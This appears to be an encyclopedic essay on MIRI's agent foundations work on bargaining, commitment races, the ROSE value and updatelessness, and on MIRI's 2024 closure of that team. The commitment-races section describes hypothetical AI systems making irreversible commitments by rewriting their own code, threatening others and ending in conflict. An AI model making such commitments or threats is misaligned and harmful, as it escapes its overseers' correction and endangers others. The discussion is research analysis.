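Programs that can read each other's code can reach binding agreements without a court to enforce them. Even this early result was only partly MIRI's. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) had six authors, two of whom, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, gave MIRI as their affiliation. The others were at Google, the University of California, Berkeley, and two smaller companies.

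A program that can make binding agreements still has to decide which ones to refuse. Yudkowsky proposed a rule for this in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), which grew out of a MIRI workshop. Suppose two programs play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. Cooperating throughout gives (12, 12), and defecting throughout gives (8, 8). One program offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth, provided that the other always cooperates. The program making the offer would get 14 and the other would get 9, which is still more than the 8 it would get if both defected throughout. But if a program is willing to accept this deal, everyone who reads its code will offer it this deal and nothing better.

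The workshop's answer was that an agent should do worse than the fair outcome only if its opponent does too. Yudkowsky noticed that this leaves room for compromise. Suppose the opponent sincerely thinks that (11, 13) is fair. Agreeing to that would reward it for a self-serving idea of fairness, but agreeing to (10, 11) would not, because the opponent gets 11 when it could have had 12. Both sides still do better than (8, 8). Each agent can therefore list outcomes that are increasingly unfair to itself and increasingly bad for the other, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), and they can look for a point where their lists meet.

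In a later comment, Yudkowsky gave a probabilistic version. One player proposes a split of $10, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The responder thinks $5 each is fair, but the proposer demands $6. The responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 and would have done better to ask for half. For any demand d above $5, the acceptance probability is just under 5/d. The responder loses money too. Against a demand for $6 it expects about $3.33 instead of the $4 it would get by always accepting, and against a demand for $9 it expects about $0.56 instead of $1.

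Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested a less wasteful scheme in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. In the example above, that would be (11, 12), which both sides prefer to (10, 11). Another commenter objected that a player would then lose nothing by assigning its opponent a low payoff, so a slightly spiteful player would do so. Under Yudkowsky's rule, this would reduce the player's own payoff.

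Both schemes require each agent to already have an idea of the fair outcome. Yudkowsky called this part "magical" and acknowledged that there is no natural scale for comparing two agents' utilities. In *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, put the rule into general mathematical form, with each player having a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. The fair sets are still an input to the theory, and two players' sets may conflict.

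### Logical time

Yudkowsky's rule deters a greedy proposer only if the proposer can foresee the refusal. The outcome therefore depends on who can predict whom, and the order in which they act is a poor guide to that. If someone can work out today what a program will choose next year, they can already react to that choice.

Abram Demski, then at MIRI, introduced a vocabulary for this kind of ordering in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018). The term "logical time" came out of a conference call with several other people. One computation is later in logical time than another if it depends on the other's result. For example, a chess player who decides against a bishop move after losing an imagined game is logically later than that game. Demski meant the idea as an aid to intuition and did not want it formally defined, except as part of a theory of logical cause and effect.

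An agent that tries to predict another is trying to be later in logical time. Two agents predicting each other are competing to be later, though being later is not always better. An agent that foresees a threat can give in to it, and the other side may have made the threat for that reason. In standard game theory, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so in a sense each comes after the other. Demski was unsure whether such loops made sense or were a flaw in the theory.

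The title of Demski's post refers to a consequence for games played only once. An agent facing a single prisoner's dilemma can examine smaller versions of the same situation, including one in which the same two players have had less time to think, and treat them as a history of past rounds. It can then play tit-for-tat, cooperating if its opponent cooperated in the logically earlier versions. Two such agents will cooperate even though they meet only once.

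Unfortunately, almost any other pattern of play can also be stable in a repeated game, including nearly constant defection, according to a group of results known as the folk theorem. Players can try to teach each other as well as learn, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do both at once. In Chicken, for example, a player might learn to drive straight at its opponent because this teaches the opponent to swerve. Repeating the repeated game does not help, since the result is a longer repeated game.

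Demski's simplest model of logical time is a machine that proves theorems in order of proof length, and a fact's logical time is when its proof appears. A predictor using a stronger logic may find a short proof of what an agent will do, even if the agent has to search through very long proofs before it acts. The agent cannot follow the predictor's reasoning, so it treats the prediction as a fact it cannot influence. It would do better in problems like Newcomb's if it acted as though it controlled the prediction.

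Something similar happens with logical induction, a method that MIRI published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with more computation. A logical inductor that has run only briefly can predict one that has run for much longer if the longer-running one has settled into a reliable pattern, though the prediction always has some chance of being wrong. One reader also pointed out that two agents may have no reason to use the same ordering, so they could disagree about which of them moved first.

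### The game of Chicken and commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) describes what can happen when agents compete for the earlier position. He credited Garrabrant, Demski and Wei Dai with describing the logical-time version earlier. Kokotajlo did not work for MIRI. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that studies conflict between AI systems, lists the essay among its research.

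The standard illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs might be as follows, with A's first:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver can swerve or go straight, and should do the opposite of what they expect the other to do. Suppose driver A can predict that driver B will choose the best response to whatever A does. A throws its steering wheel out of the window where B can see it. B can now get −1 by swerving or −10 by going straight, so B swerves and A gets 1.

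But B may have predicted that A will throw out the wheel only if A expects B to respond sensibly, so B resolves to go straight whatever A does. If A learns of this while it can still steer, A will swerve and B will get 1. A can predict that too, and can avoid being the one who swerves by committing to go straight before it thinks about B's plans. B has the same reason to commit before thinking about A's. If both do so, neither knows the other's plans, and they crash for −10 each.

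The agents at risk are those Kokotajlo calls consequentialists, who choose only by expected consequences and disregard how their options came about. They are "bullies" because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters more. *The Commitment Races problem* explains that the order that matters is the one in which each agent learns about the other and commits, on its own subjective timeline. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so these agents have a strong incentive to do it early, and they do it before they have thought much about game theory.

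Kokotajlo's worst case involves two AI systems that each try to defend themselves. Both resolve to punish bullies severely, but one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose the systems are dividing 100, and the first can use no more than 60. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 37.5 and the second 62.5, so that each gets 62.5% of its maximum. If the first system follows Nash and demands 50, and the second follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and demands 62.5, each considers the other a bully and they end up at war.

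Kokotajlo argued that even a capable AI might make a foolish commitment before it was wise enough to know better, because waiting would weaken its bargaining position. Human societies keep threats fairly rare, but an AI could make an irreversible commitment by changing its own code, others could verify that commitment more easily, and the AI might be hard to retaliate against. Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem was serious, but he thought it might turn out to matter even more than giving AI the right values, because the stakes were so high.

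The philosopher Derek Parfit had described much of this in 1984. In his story, two people on a desert island can read each other's dispositions perfectly. One becomes a person who always carries out threats, and uses a bomb to enslave the other. The victim escapes by becoming, just as visibly, someone who always ignores threats. Then the bomber forgets this change and demands a coconut, the victim refuses, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit thought it was rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats but irrational to act on it in that moment. Schwarz and MacAskill later made the same distinction when they criticised FDT.

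One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay pointed out that a commitment is useless if the opponent never learns of it. A driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel if the other driver is blindfolded, and an agent can similarly refuse to simulate its opponent. Kokotajlo replied that races could still happen, since a driver might wrongly expect the other not to wear a blindfold. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) revived the idea for artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people, and mainly advised against simulating the other side before committing. Within days, the writer reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the narrower claim that the proposal could stop a small conflict between two commitments from becoming a disaster. A trainee at an AI safety research programme suggested a compulsory delay before any commitment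 becomes binding, so that each side could withdraw after seeing what the others had done, but acknowledged that this could set off new races.

### Bargaining values and threats

Agents would have less to race over if they could agree in advance on what split is fair. In a 2022 series on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Alex Appel (who writes as Diffractor) looked for a fair split that does not reward threats. Appel posted the series as original research, and it was not a MIRI paper.

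The series starts from the cooperative-competitive or "CoCo" value, which the game theorists Adam and Ehud Kalai had proposed for games in which the players can pay each other. They split any two-player game into two parts. In the cooperative part, the players share the same payoff and maximise it together. In the competitive part, one player's gain is the other's loss. With U_A and U_B for the payoffs of Alice and Bob, the CoCo value for Alice is

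½ max(U_A + U_B) + ½ v

where v is the value of a contest in which Alice tries to raise U_A − U_B and Bob tries to lower it. Bob gets the same first term minus ½ v.

For games with more than two players, Appel combined this with the Shapley value, an older method of dividing what a group produces. The players join the group one at a time, and each receives the average of what it adds across all possible orders. When the players cannot pay each other, Appel started from an efficient outcome, used the trade-offs available there as exchange rates between the players' utilities, calculated each player's share in this imaginary currency and converted it back. If the result is the starting outcome, that outcome is an equilibrium. The Nash bargaining solution, the CoCo value and the Shapley value are all special cases of this equilibrium.

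Appel acknowledged that the economist John Harsanyi had reached the same equilibrium in a different way. In *Bargaining and value* (1996), Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell had also unified the Nash and Shapley solutions, using an explicit model of how people bargain. The newer part of Appel's work was about threats.

Appel explained in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (2022) that the CoCo value depends on contests in which each side tries to do well relative to the other, so it pays to be good at causing harm. Suppose Bob has a plot of land next to Alice's house. He can use it in three ways, and all Alice can do is pay him:

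| Bob's action | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant flowers | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Plant potatoes | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Burn rubbish | −20 | 0 | −20 |

Planting flowers gives the highest total payoff, 12. In the contest, Bob would burn rubbish, because that makes Alice's payoff minus his own as low as possible, at −20. The CoCo value is therefore 6 − 10 = −4 for Alice and 6 + 10 = 16 for Bob, so he plants flowers and she pays him 14. If he had no rubbish to burn, the contest would be worth −4, and she would get 4 and he would get 8. Bob therefore gains 8 from being able to burn rubbish, even though he never does, and he would gain more if the smoke were worse for Alice.

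### The ROSE value

Appel's alternative is the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". Under it, Alice should ignore the rubbish. Without a deal, Bob would do best by planting potatoes, worth 4 to him. Alice pays him 2, plus a cent so that he prefers the deal, to plant flowers instead. He ends up with 4 and she ends up with 8.

Appel proved that this is the only answer that satisfies five conditions when one player can only pay. The proof is easy to follow in the example:

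1. Suppose at first that Bob can only plant flowers or press a button that gives Alice 8 and him 4. Alice is sure of at least 8 and Bob can secure 4. No outcome totals more than 12, so they must get exactly 8 and 4. This step assumes that nobody accepts less than they can guarantee alone.
2. Let Bob also destroy any amount of either player's payoff. By the condition that Appel calls threat resistance, this changes nothing.
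3. Add potatoes and burning rubbish. Bob could already produce both results by pressing the button and destroying some of the payoffs, so these options are redundant and also change nothing.
4. Remove the button and the power to destroy. Losing options cannot help Bob, so he gets at most 4. He can still get 4 from potatoes, so he gets exactly 4. The outcome has to be efficient, which leaves 8 for Alice.

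When both players have real choices, someone has to move first. Appel linked this to logical time. If Alice picks an action knowing how Bob will respond, Bob can pick a policy for responding so as to influence her, and she can then pick a policy for reacting to his policies. At higher levels of this reasoning, both tend towards threatening the worst they can do unless the other gives in. Appel therefore stopped at the lowest level, where one player moves first and the other responds with whatever is best for itself, and averaged over which player moves first.

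With the initiative, Alice can keep S_A, the most she can extract by choosing an action and paying Bob just enough to respond in the way that is best for them jointly:

S_A = max over a of [max over b of (U_A + U_B) − max over b of U_B]

Here a is Alice's action, which may be a lottery, and b is Bob's response to it. If it is a lottery, Bob knows the odds but not the result. S_B is the same quantity with the roles reversed. The ROSE value for Alice is

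½ max(U_A + U_B) + ½ (S_A − S_B)

In the example, S_A is 12 − 4 = 8 and S_B is 4, so Alice gets 6 + 2 = 8, as before. In the game of Chicken above, if the drivers can pay each other, whoever has the initiative can go straight and get 1 while the other gets −1. Averaging over the two orders gives each driver 0.

Appel's ROSE value is also less sensitive to the disagreement point than Nash's solution. In the earlier example of splitting 100, a threat to harm the second party if talks failed raised the first party's share from 60 to 70 under Nash's solution. Under the ROSE value, the first party still gets 60, provided that the second has nothing to give up beyond its share of the 100. The first party can ask for at most 100, and the second for at most 80, since otherwise the first would take its outside option of 20. The ROSE value gives the first party the midpoint between 100 and 20, and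 the threat changes neither number.

Using the Shapley method to extend the two-player ROSE value to larger groups can fail. In Appel's example, housemates share a home with a bomb that will explode unless someone puts a dollar into it, and the bomb is treated as a player that loses 1 by not exploding. The method gave the bomb slightly more than −1, but it could get 0 by exploding, so it would explode. Averaging over every order of initiative among all the players fixed this, so that no player gets less than it can guarantee alone.

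Appel did not consider the problem of threats solved. The proof of uniqueness covers only the case in which one player can do nothing but pay. When money cannot change hands, there may be several ROSE solutions, and the players must bargain over which to use. Threat resistance covers only harm that a player can inflict regardless of what the other does. A player can still profit from a policy of harming the other if the other responds in an unwelcome way, although the profit depends on what the policy wins for that player, not on how much the harm would hurt the other. One commenter doubted that all such policies should count as threats, since someone who defends their gold against a thief is doing the same thing.

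Another commenter imagined a baker whose bread will go in the bin unless Alice buys it. She owes a cent for it under the ROSE value, so the baker has to settle the price before buying the ingredients. Much therefore still depends on when the bargaining starts. Others noted that the ROSE value is a candidate for a shared norm and is largely separate from decision theory. It defines a threat-resistant split, but an agent that has already committed to demanding more has no reason to adopt it.

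### Garrabrant's geometric rationality

Garrabrant, still at MIRI, approached bargaining differently in *Geometric Rationality* (2022), a series of LessWrong posts. Ordinary expected utility is an arithmetic average weighted by probability. A geometric average instead raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. For someone with an even chance of being either party to an agreement, gains of 10 and 1 have a higher arithmetic average than gains of 4 and 4 (5.5 versus 4), but a lower geometric average (about 3.2 versus 4).

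Maximising the geometric average of two parties' gains also maximises their product, which gives the Nash bargaining solution. Rescaling either party's utilities does not change which agreement this selects, but it can change which agreement has the largest sum of gains. Garrabrant presented the Nash solution as combining utilitarian and egalitarian ideas. The parties' utilities can be weighted so that the Nash agreement both maximises the weighted total and gives the parties equal weighted gains.

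This way of choosing breaks a standard axiom of expected utility, under which a lottery between two options cannot be better than both. Suppose two people want a single ticket worth 1 to whoever gets it. Giving it to either person makes the product of their gains zero. Tossing a coin for it gives each an expected gain of 0.5, and the product of 0.25 makes the toss better than either option. Once the coin has landed, the loser gains nothing by honouring the deal, so the deal holds only if both stick to the policy they chose beforehand. Geometric averaging therefore needs some form of updatelessness. It also needs a disagreement point, so it is as open to threats as Nash's solution. Geometric UDT later combined this approach with updateless decision theory.

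### Soto's argument about priors

Martín Soto argued on LessWrong in February 2024, a few months before MIRI closed the team, that updatelessness would not by itself solve these problems. Some people had expected it to, because they thought superintelligent agents would all be updateless and would therefore cooperate. Soto was not on MIRI's staff, but he had worked with Demski on updatelessness about logical facts and had discussed the subject with staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

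Soto argues that learning about an opponent can both help and hurt an agent. In Chicken, a driver who looks first and then makes the best response will never crash, but an opponent who knows this will go straight. Ignoring the opponent avoids that kind of exploitation but risks a crash. The same problem can arise when the driver only thinks about what the opponent might do, because doing so is a crude way of simulating the opponent. An updateless agent uses its prior to decide in advance which information its later choices may depend on.

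With the payoffs in the table above, suppose a driver expects that if it waits, the other will commit and leave it with −1. If it commits at once, it gets 1 if the other gives way, which has probability p, and −10 otherwise. Its expected payoff from committing is 11p − 10, which is greater than −1 when p is above about 0.82. A driver whose prior puts p at 0.9 will therefore commit, and one whose prior puts it at 0.7 will wait. If two drivers who both put p at 0.9 meet, they crash, although each made the better choice given its prior.

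Soto argued that an opponent could still exploit an agent that learned everything first and then decided which facts to use, because that decision would depend on what the agent had learned. If the decision did not depend on what it had learned, the agent would be updateless again. Soto and Demski had built a framework that used logical induction to let an agent keep learning, but what the agent should update on remained a free parameter. Appel had unpublished results suggesting that updateless policies were not too hard to compute and did well in the long run, but only on the assumption that little of the available information was harmful to learn. Soto thought open-minded updatelessness, which limits what an agent commits to, could help an agent choose better commitments but would not remove the trade-off.

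Greater intelligence may not help, because the opponents would be more intelligent too. Soto compared the problem to beating a copy of oneself at Go, which does not get easier as one improves. Soto thought it unlikely that most superintelligent agents would settle on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily, but did not rule out practical remedies. Most strategic thinking might turn out to be safe, and people who saw an early AI about to make a naive commitment could teach it facts that are safe to know.

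### Would capable agents avoid the trap?

In his comment on Kokotajlo's essay, Yudkowsky wrote that commitment races happen only between agents who will "act like idiots" when an opponent seems committed. Against other agents, a proposer who demands $6 of the $10 gets slightly less than $5 on average, however early it commits. He had developed timeless decision theory because he doubted that two fully rational agents would have to defect against each other, and he similarly doubted that they would have to race. He also objected to Soto's picture of updateless agents as afraid to learn. In his view, such an agent can learn anything safely because it responds to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted.

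His rule does make Kokotajlo's war less likely. In the example where one party follows Nash and the other follows Kalai and Smorodinsky, the second demands 62.5 and the first thinks 50 is fair. The first can accept with a probability just under 50/62.5, or 80%. The second then expects slightly less than 50 and the first about 30, with a one-in-five chance that talks fail. A commenter on Soto's post suggested a similar policy for Chicken, in which a driver goes straight often enough that a committed opponent regrets committing. With the payoffs above, that is slightly more than one time in eleven. Against a committed opponent, this driver averages about −1.8, which is worse than the −1 from always swerving.

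The policy is worth that cost if it discourages opponents from committing. Soto replied that the opponent may be trying the same thing. It could check which split the other side considers fair and punish any difference from its own idea of fairness. Each side would then try to shape the other's incentives, and which of them should adapt depends on what they believed at the start. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently smart agents would not reward each other for moving to a higher level of strategy. If an opponent insisted on playing that way, he would refuse every offer below $9, whatever level it chose. Soto pointed out that the agent who refuses also loses the dollar it was offered, and asked why most superintelligent agents should share Yudkowsky's intuition about fairness.

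Another commenter added that the race takes place before the agents choose their programs, when they have no common knowledge of each other. Two copies of the same agent in a prisoner's dilemma have an obvious outcome to aim for, but in an unequal game several splits can seem fair. An agent that refuses to give in cannot be exploited, but it can still suffer if it meets one that committed earlier to punishing refusal.

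Kokotajlo largely agreed with Yudkowsky about agents that deserve to be called rational. He worried that people might build some other kind of agent, or that an AI might pick up simple ideas about best responses early on and commit before it outgrew them. He was fairly optimistic, partly because an AI could postpone thinking about hostile agents until it understood bargaining better. Dai was less optimistic. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and was not sure that it had a good solution even in theory. He noted that people often give in to threats, including empty ones, and that an AI that learned from them might do the same. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he did not know how to resolve. He wrote that he had been describing properties that a solution would need, and had no way to derive one from first principles.

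## Why MIRI closed its agent foundations team

Soto published his argument in February 2024, a month after MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. At the end of June, MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team, including Garrabrant and Demski. Its leaders had been losing confidence in research for several years and had already given up on another programme.

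### The engineering programme of 2017

In 2013 MIRI chose research over outreach, partly because it considered research its comparative advantage. Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge were starting to inform the public about AI and had prestige that MIRI could not match, while MIRI had become a hub for the mathematics. MIRI divided the open problems into those that researchers could already state mathematically, such as the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates for self-modifying systems, and those that were still too confusing to state precisely, such as how to extrapolate human values. It hoped to turn the second kind, which it called "philosophy problems", into mathematical ones over time.

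MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that senior staff now expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, sooner than before. Part of their evidence was AlphaGo, a program that had overtaken the best human Go players without any major new idea. The researchers disagreed about dates, and on average they still saw a medium-to-high probability of no AGI by 2035. But a shorter timeline favoured research that could produce results soon, and made it more likely that the first AGI would resemble existing machine learning systems. MIRI used much the same reasoning, with shorter estimates, when it closed the agent foundations team in 2024.

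That year MIRI moved its main effort to projects based on ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) only outlined them, because the institute had begun to keep most of its results private. Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a vast number of internal values step by step to reduce the system's errors, and the resulting systems are hard to interpret. MIRI wanted an alternative that would be just as general but transparent from the start. Its researchers wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. They did not expect to compete with ordinary machine learning, and Soares warned that the new methods would not be able to classify pictures of cats any time soon.

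MIRI's new projects had the same purpose as agent foundations. Soares called it "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. A theory of agents might let engineers see the problem of building a safe AGI clearly, though it would not tell them how to build one. Soares wrote that people who were not excited by logical induction or FDT would probably not be excited by the new work either. MIRI knew no way to speed up agent foundations except by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician with very similar research taste to the existing team, whereas the new projects could use good engineers from many backgrounds.

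MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) still called an expanded version of agent foundations a major focus. It also graded the public part of that research on a scale where 1 means limited progress, 3 modest progress and 5 sizable progress:

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Embedded world-models (including logical induction) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Robust delegation (including trust in successors) | 3 | 4 | 4 |

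MIRI gave decision theory a modest 3 in each of the three years, as it had predicted. The main results of 2017 included Garrabrant's cooperative oracles and a better understanding of how CDT relates to EDT. Robust delegation went much better that year than the 1 MIRI had predicted. In two further areas, how to make systems tolerate their designers' errors and how to specify what they should value, MIRI had given itself three 1s and a 2 for 2015 and 2016. By MIRI's own marks, the programme was advancing steadily on some theoretical questions and hardly at all on the questions closest to building a safe system.

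In 2018 nobody working on the new engineering projects expected them to end soon. By December 2020 Soares had concluded that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main work. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports that he could not tell whether the researchers had carried out the plan badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong. But the work was going slowly and the field had a deadline, so he thought it was better to give up the project and look for one with a real chance of influencing how people built the first AGI.

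His verdict did not cover agent foundations. In the same update, MIRI named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of the year. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a mathematical model in which the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides up the situation. The other was infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy with Appel about reasoning when the truth may not be among the reasoner's hypotheses. Some readers took the update to mean that MIRI was giving up on agent foundations, and an employee explained that the institute was scaling back only the newer projects.

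### Less hope for research, more for policy

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for a new plan and supported both research programmes on a smaller scale. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it. According to an employee, MIRI had two thresholds for ideas about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. If an idea offered "even a tiny scrap of hope" and lacked money, MIRI would make sure it got some, at MIRI or elsewhere. The whole institute would adopt any idea that offered a significant amount of hope. Several ideas passed the lower threshold but none passed the higher one, so each MIRI researcher pursued whatever they thought best.

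Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive in 2023, explained in the January 2024 strategy update why MIRI had changed its mind. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of the staff had expected, and some of them now found it more plausible that people could build a dangerous AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. The public and politicians were also taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in Time, which called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum on AI that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday.

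MIRI therefore set itself three objectives: to make governments more likely to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, to explain its views to a broad audience, and to continue investing in "a portfolio of research". The first two would probably rank above the third. MIRI thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

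The update also reported a fall 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers. Their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years, around 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one researcher's estimate of 52 years, but a majority expected AGI in less than ten.

In a footnote, Bourgon gave another reason Soares and Yudkowsky doubted technical research. They believed humanity should first enhance human intelligence, for example by running detailed copies of human brains on computers, and then leave technical alignment to the smarter people who resulted. If they were right, a small team of present-day mathematicians would be the wrong people for the job even with plenty of time.

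### The parting

The January update announced no cuts to research. Bourgon wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment research programmes and expanding the research team, both to communicate its results better and to explore new ideas. In MIRI's April newsletter, Harlan Stewart, a new member of the communications staff, repeated that the institute was continuing to support various technical research programmes. The new research jobs he described were in technical governance, which meant designing and testing the technical parts of AI regulation. The technical governance team had two members, Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and MIRI hoped to have five to eight by the end of the year.

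MIRI's June newsletter announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and that its members would continue as independent researchers. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but as AI advanced, they grew more pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results in time and turned to other priorities.

Senior leaders had considered changing what the team worked on or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which a nonprofit lends a project its legal status and administration. Like AI Impacts, a research group MIRI already sponsored, the team would have had funding reserved for its use alone. MIRI called some of the team's work "stellar" but wrote that parting ways "made the most sense", without explaining why it rejected the alternatives.

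Demski was blunter, writing later that summer that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. By then Demski had been out of a job for just over a month and had not found new funding. Much of Demski's research time in the first half of the year had gone to the process that led to the decision, and then to applying for grants and jobs. MIRI was therefore probably already discussing the team's future when Stewart wrote in April that research would continue.

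In its January update, MIRI did not strictly promise to keep this team. It counted work in support of policy as research and did not say which alignment programmes would grow. Still, few readers in January would have guessed that its longest-running research programme would be gone by July. MIRI did not stop funding safety research altogether, though some people later claimed it had. After the announcement, an employee wrote that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more directions in future.

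### The case for closing the team

Soares had made the general argument in 2020 that a field with a deadline should abandon work that is going too slowly. After ten years, some of the main problems in agent foundations were still open. Nobody had a general method for producing the graph that FDT needed, and nobody could derive from first principles what two bargaining agents should consider fair. Bourgon wrote that people, including those at MIRI, had made little progress on alignment compared with what was needed. If the researchers' median estimate was right, the team had about eight years left to finish its theory and get AI developers to use it.

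There were also organisational reasons for a split, which several people outside MIRI found convincing. An advocacy group could take more controversial positions if it did not have to worry about the effect on its researchers, and the researchers could seek money from funders who disliked MIRI's politics. One person had drafted an open letter against the closure but never published it. After talking to the team, this person decided that the researchers would be better off in their own organisation, where they could set their agenda and budget, than in one that no longer had much hope for their work.

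This is a good argument for independence, but it depends on the new organisation being created. Fiscal sponsorship would have given the team much of the same independence without interrupting its support, which is partly why MIRI's decision surprised people.

### The objection from a pause

One commenter on the June announcement argued that a pause in AI development is valuable because of what people do with the extra time. The commenter asked why MIRI, if it wanted governments to halt AI, would not at least lend its legal status to research on the problems that had to be solved before development could safely resume.

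The objection is strong because better prospects for a pause also make the research more valuable. Let p be the probability that governments pause AI for long enough, and s the probability that agent foundations research then makes the difference between success and failure. If the research has no chance of finishing without a pause, its chance of mattering is p × s. If MIRI's policy work raises p from 5% to 10%, the research becomes twice as valuable. Better prospects in policy may still justify moving money and staff there, where they would do more good. But those prospects do not justify a lower opinion of the research, and they are a weak reason to refuse support that would have required little of MIRI.

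MIRI could still defend the closure if it thought s was very small, or if the research could wait until the pause had begun. Soares and Yudkowsky had a reason to think both, since they wanted people to use a pause to enhance human intelligence first. The commenter had anticipated this reply and argued that the enhanced people would want as much earlier work as possible to build on. Waiting also risks losing researchers to other fields after their jobs end, and MIRI had found replacements hard to recruit.

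A MIRI employee said that the leadership did not have enough hope for agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the employee personally considered its existence a net benefit. MIRI was open to alignment projects that would be valuable only if there was a pause, as well as to those that might succeed without one. This suggests that its leaders thought s was small. It also suggests that they had raised their standards, since a few years earlier they would have supported an idea that offered only a tiny amount of hope and had no other funding.

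### Research as MIRI's comparative advantage

Within MIRI, Thiergart, who managed the research programme, dissented in a footnote to the January update. Thiergart agreed that MIRI could contribute to policy and communications in the short term, but thought research was its greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. Thiergart also thought that arguments about AI risk grounded in technical work, and ideally in experiments, would do more to persuade government advisers, regulators and AI companies than philosophical arguments aimed at the public, and doubted that regulation would achieve much within one to three years.

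MIRI had made the same argument for itself in 2013. However, Thiergart was not defending the agent foundations team as it stood. Thiergart wanted more experimental researchers and more work on safety standards, and mentioned agent foundations as experience that could help produce theoretical frameworks for regulators. MIRI partly followed this advice when it set up the technical governance team with Thiergart as one of its first two members. The agent foundations team might have done similar work if MIRI had redirected it.

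### Whether the research could still have succeeded

Other critics thought that MIRI had underestimated the chance of a breakthrough. One argued that researchers could solve alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years. The critic counted only about 10 to 20 people who had ever tried to develop an original approach, many of whom shared the same basic assumptions. The critic compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists who searched for the ether because they were sure that absolute rest existed. Einstein's progress looked sudden, as did Newton's and Darwin's. A researcher about to succeed may look to outsiders like someone doing "some weird thing over there".

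The examples are all successes, so they can't be used to estimate how often such attempts fail. The point about numbers is more persuasive. A failure by 10 or 20 people with similar views is weak evidence that a problem is too hard for anyone to solve in time. But it is also a reason to fund people with different assumptions, and many of the shared assumptions came from MIRI's team. Another critic agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky that the work they had funded was unlikely to yield much, but had high hopes for other theoretical approaches, most of which came from outside MIRI. One was singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn.

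A third commenter, who had been arguing with MIRI since at least 2011, thought that in its early years it had been overconfident that it could quickly build a safe AI by itself, and that it now seemed overconfident that alignment was too difficult. The commenter supported a pause, but worried that if MIRI staked its reputation on the difficulty of alignment and researchers then appeared to make progress, people would stop listening to other warnings about AI.

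Secrecy may be another explanation for the slow progress. MIRI had kept much of its work secret since 2017, and Demski felt burned out by this. The idea was always that "something would happen" if the researchers found something good enough, but Demski never knew what. Secret research also lacks the feedback that public research gets, and Demski's impression, contrary to some views at MIRI, was that this slowed the work considerably. If so, the same people might make faster progress in the open. The published record isn't enough to test this, because MIRI warned in 2020 that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

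Finally, some commenters feared that the decision would discourage talented people. One called it a net negative for the community because it had demoralised young researchers who might have worked on the problem. Another wanted MIRI to try a training programme lasting several years, like a university degree, before it gave up. In reply to the first, someone who had also found the news demoralising argued that an organisation should do what it thinks will work, and not pretend to be hopeful to keep others trying. MIRI could hardly have hidden its pessimism, but it could have sponsored the team while expressing it, which would have discouraged young researchers less.

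### Timelines in 2026

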